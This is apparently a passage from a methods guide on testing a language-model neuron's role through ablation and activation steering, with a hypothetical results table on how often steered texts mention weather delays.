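3. Ablate the neuron where it is naturally active. On 500 weather reports, setting the activation to 0.1 lowers the total probability of words like "delayed" from 6.0% to 4.8%. Doing the same to ten other neurons with similar activations changes it by at most 0.2 points.
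4. Clamp the activation at several values, inside and outside the normal range, on 200 unrelated prompts. Steer from the last prompt token onward and let the model write at least 30 tokens. For a gated neuron, repeat this with negative values.
5. Give ten random neurons from the same layer a push of the same length, and report the KL divergence for all of them.
6. Measure word variety, read a sample of the texts, and have people rate 100 of them without knowing which are steered, to check the judge.
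7. Ask the judge about both descriptions on the same texts.

Suppose steps 4 to 7 give these results:

| Activation | Texts about delays | Texts about bad weather | Texts about delays, random neurons | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 3% | 2% | 3% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 14% | 3% | 3% | 0.98 |
| 16 | 37% | 4% | 4% | 0.93 |
| 40 | 71% | 4% | 5% | 0.41 |

The last row shouldn't count, though its result looks the most impressive, because the push is as long as the stream itself and the text is incoherent. The row for 16 shows that the neuron is useful for steering, but the neuron never reaches that activation naturally. At 8, the highest natural activation, 14% of the texts mention delays (95% interval about 10% to 20%), compared with 3% for the random neurons, so the output-side description passes the test within the neuron's normal range. "Bad weather"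 correctly describes what activates the neuron but doesn't help predict what steering it does. On real weather reports, the neuron accounts for about a fifth of the probability of the delay words, so its ordinary role is real but modest.
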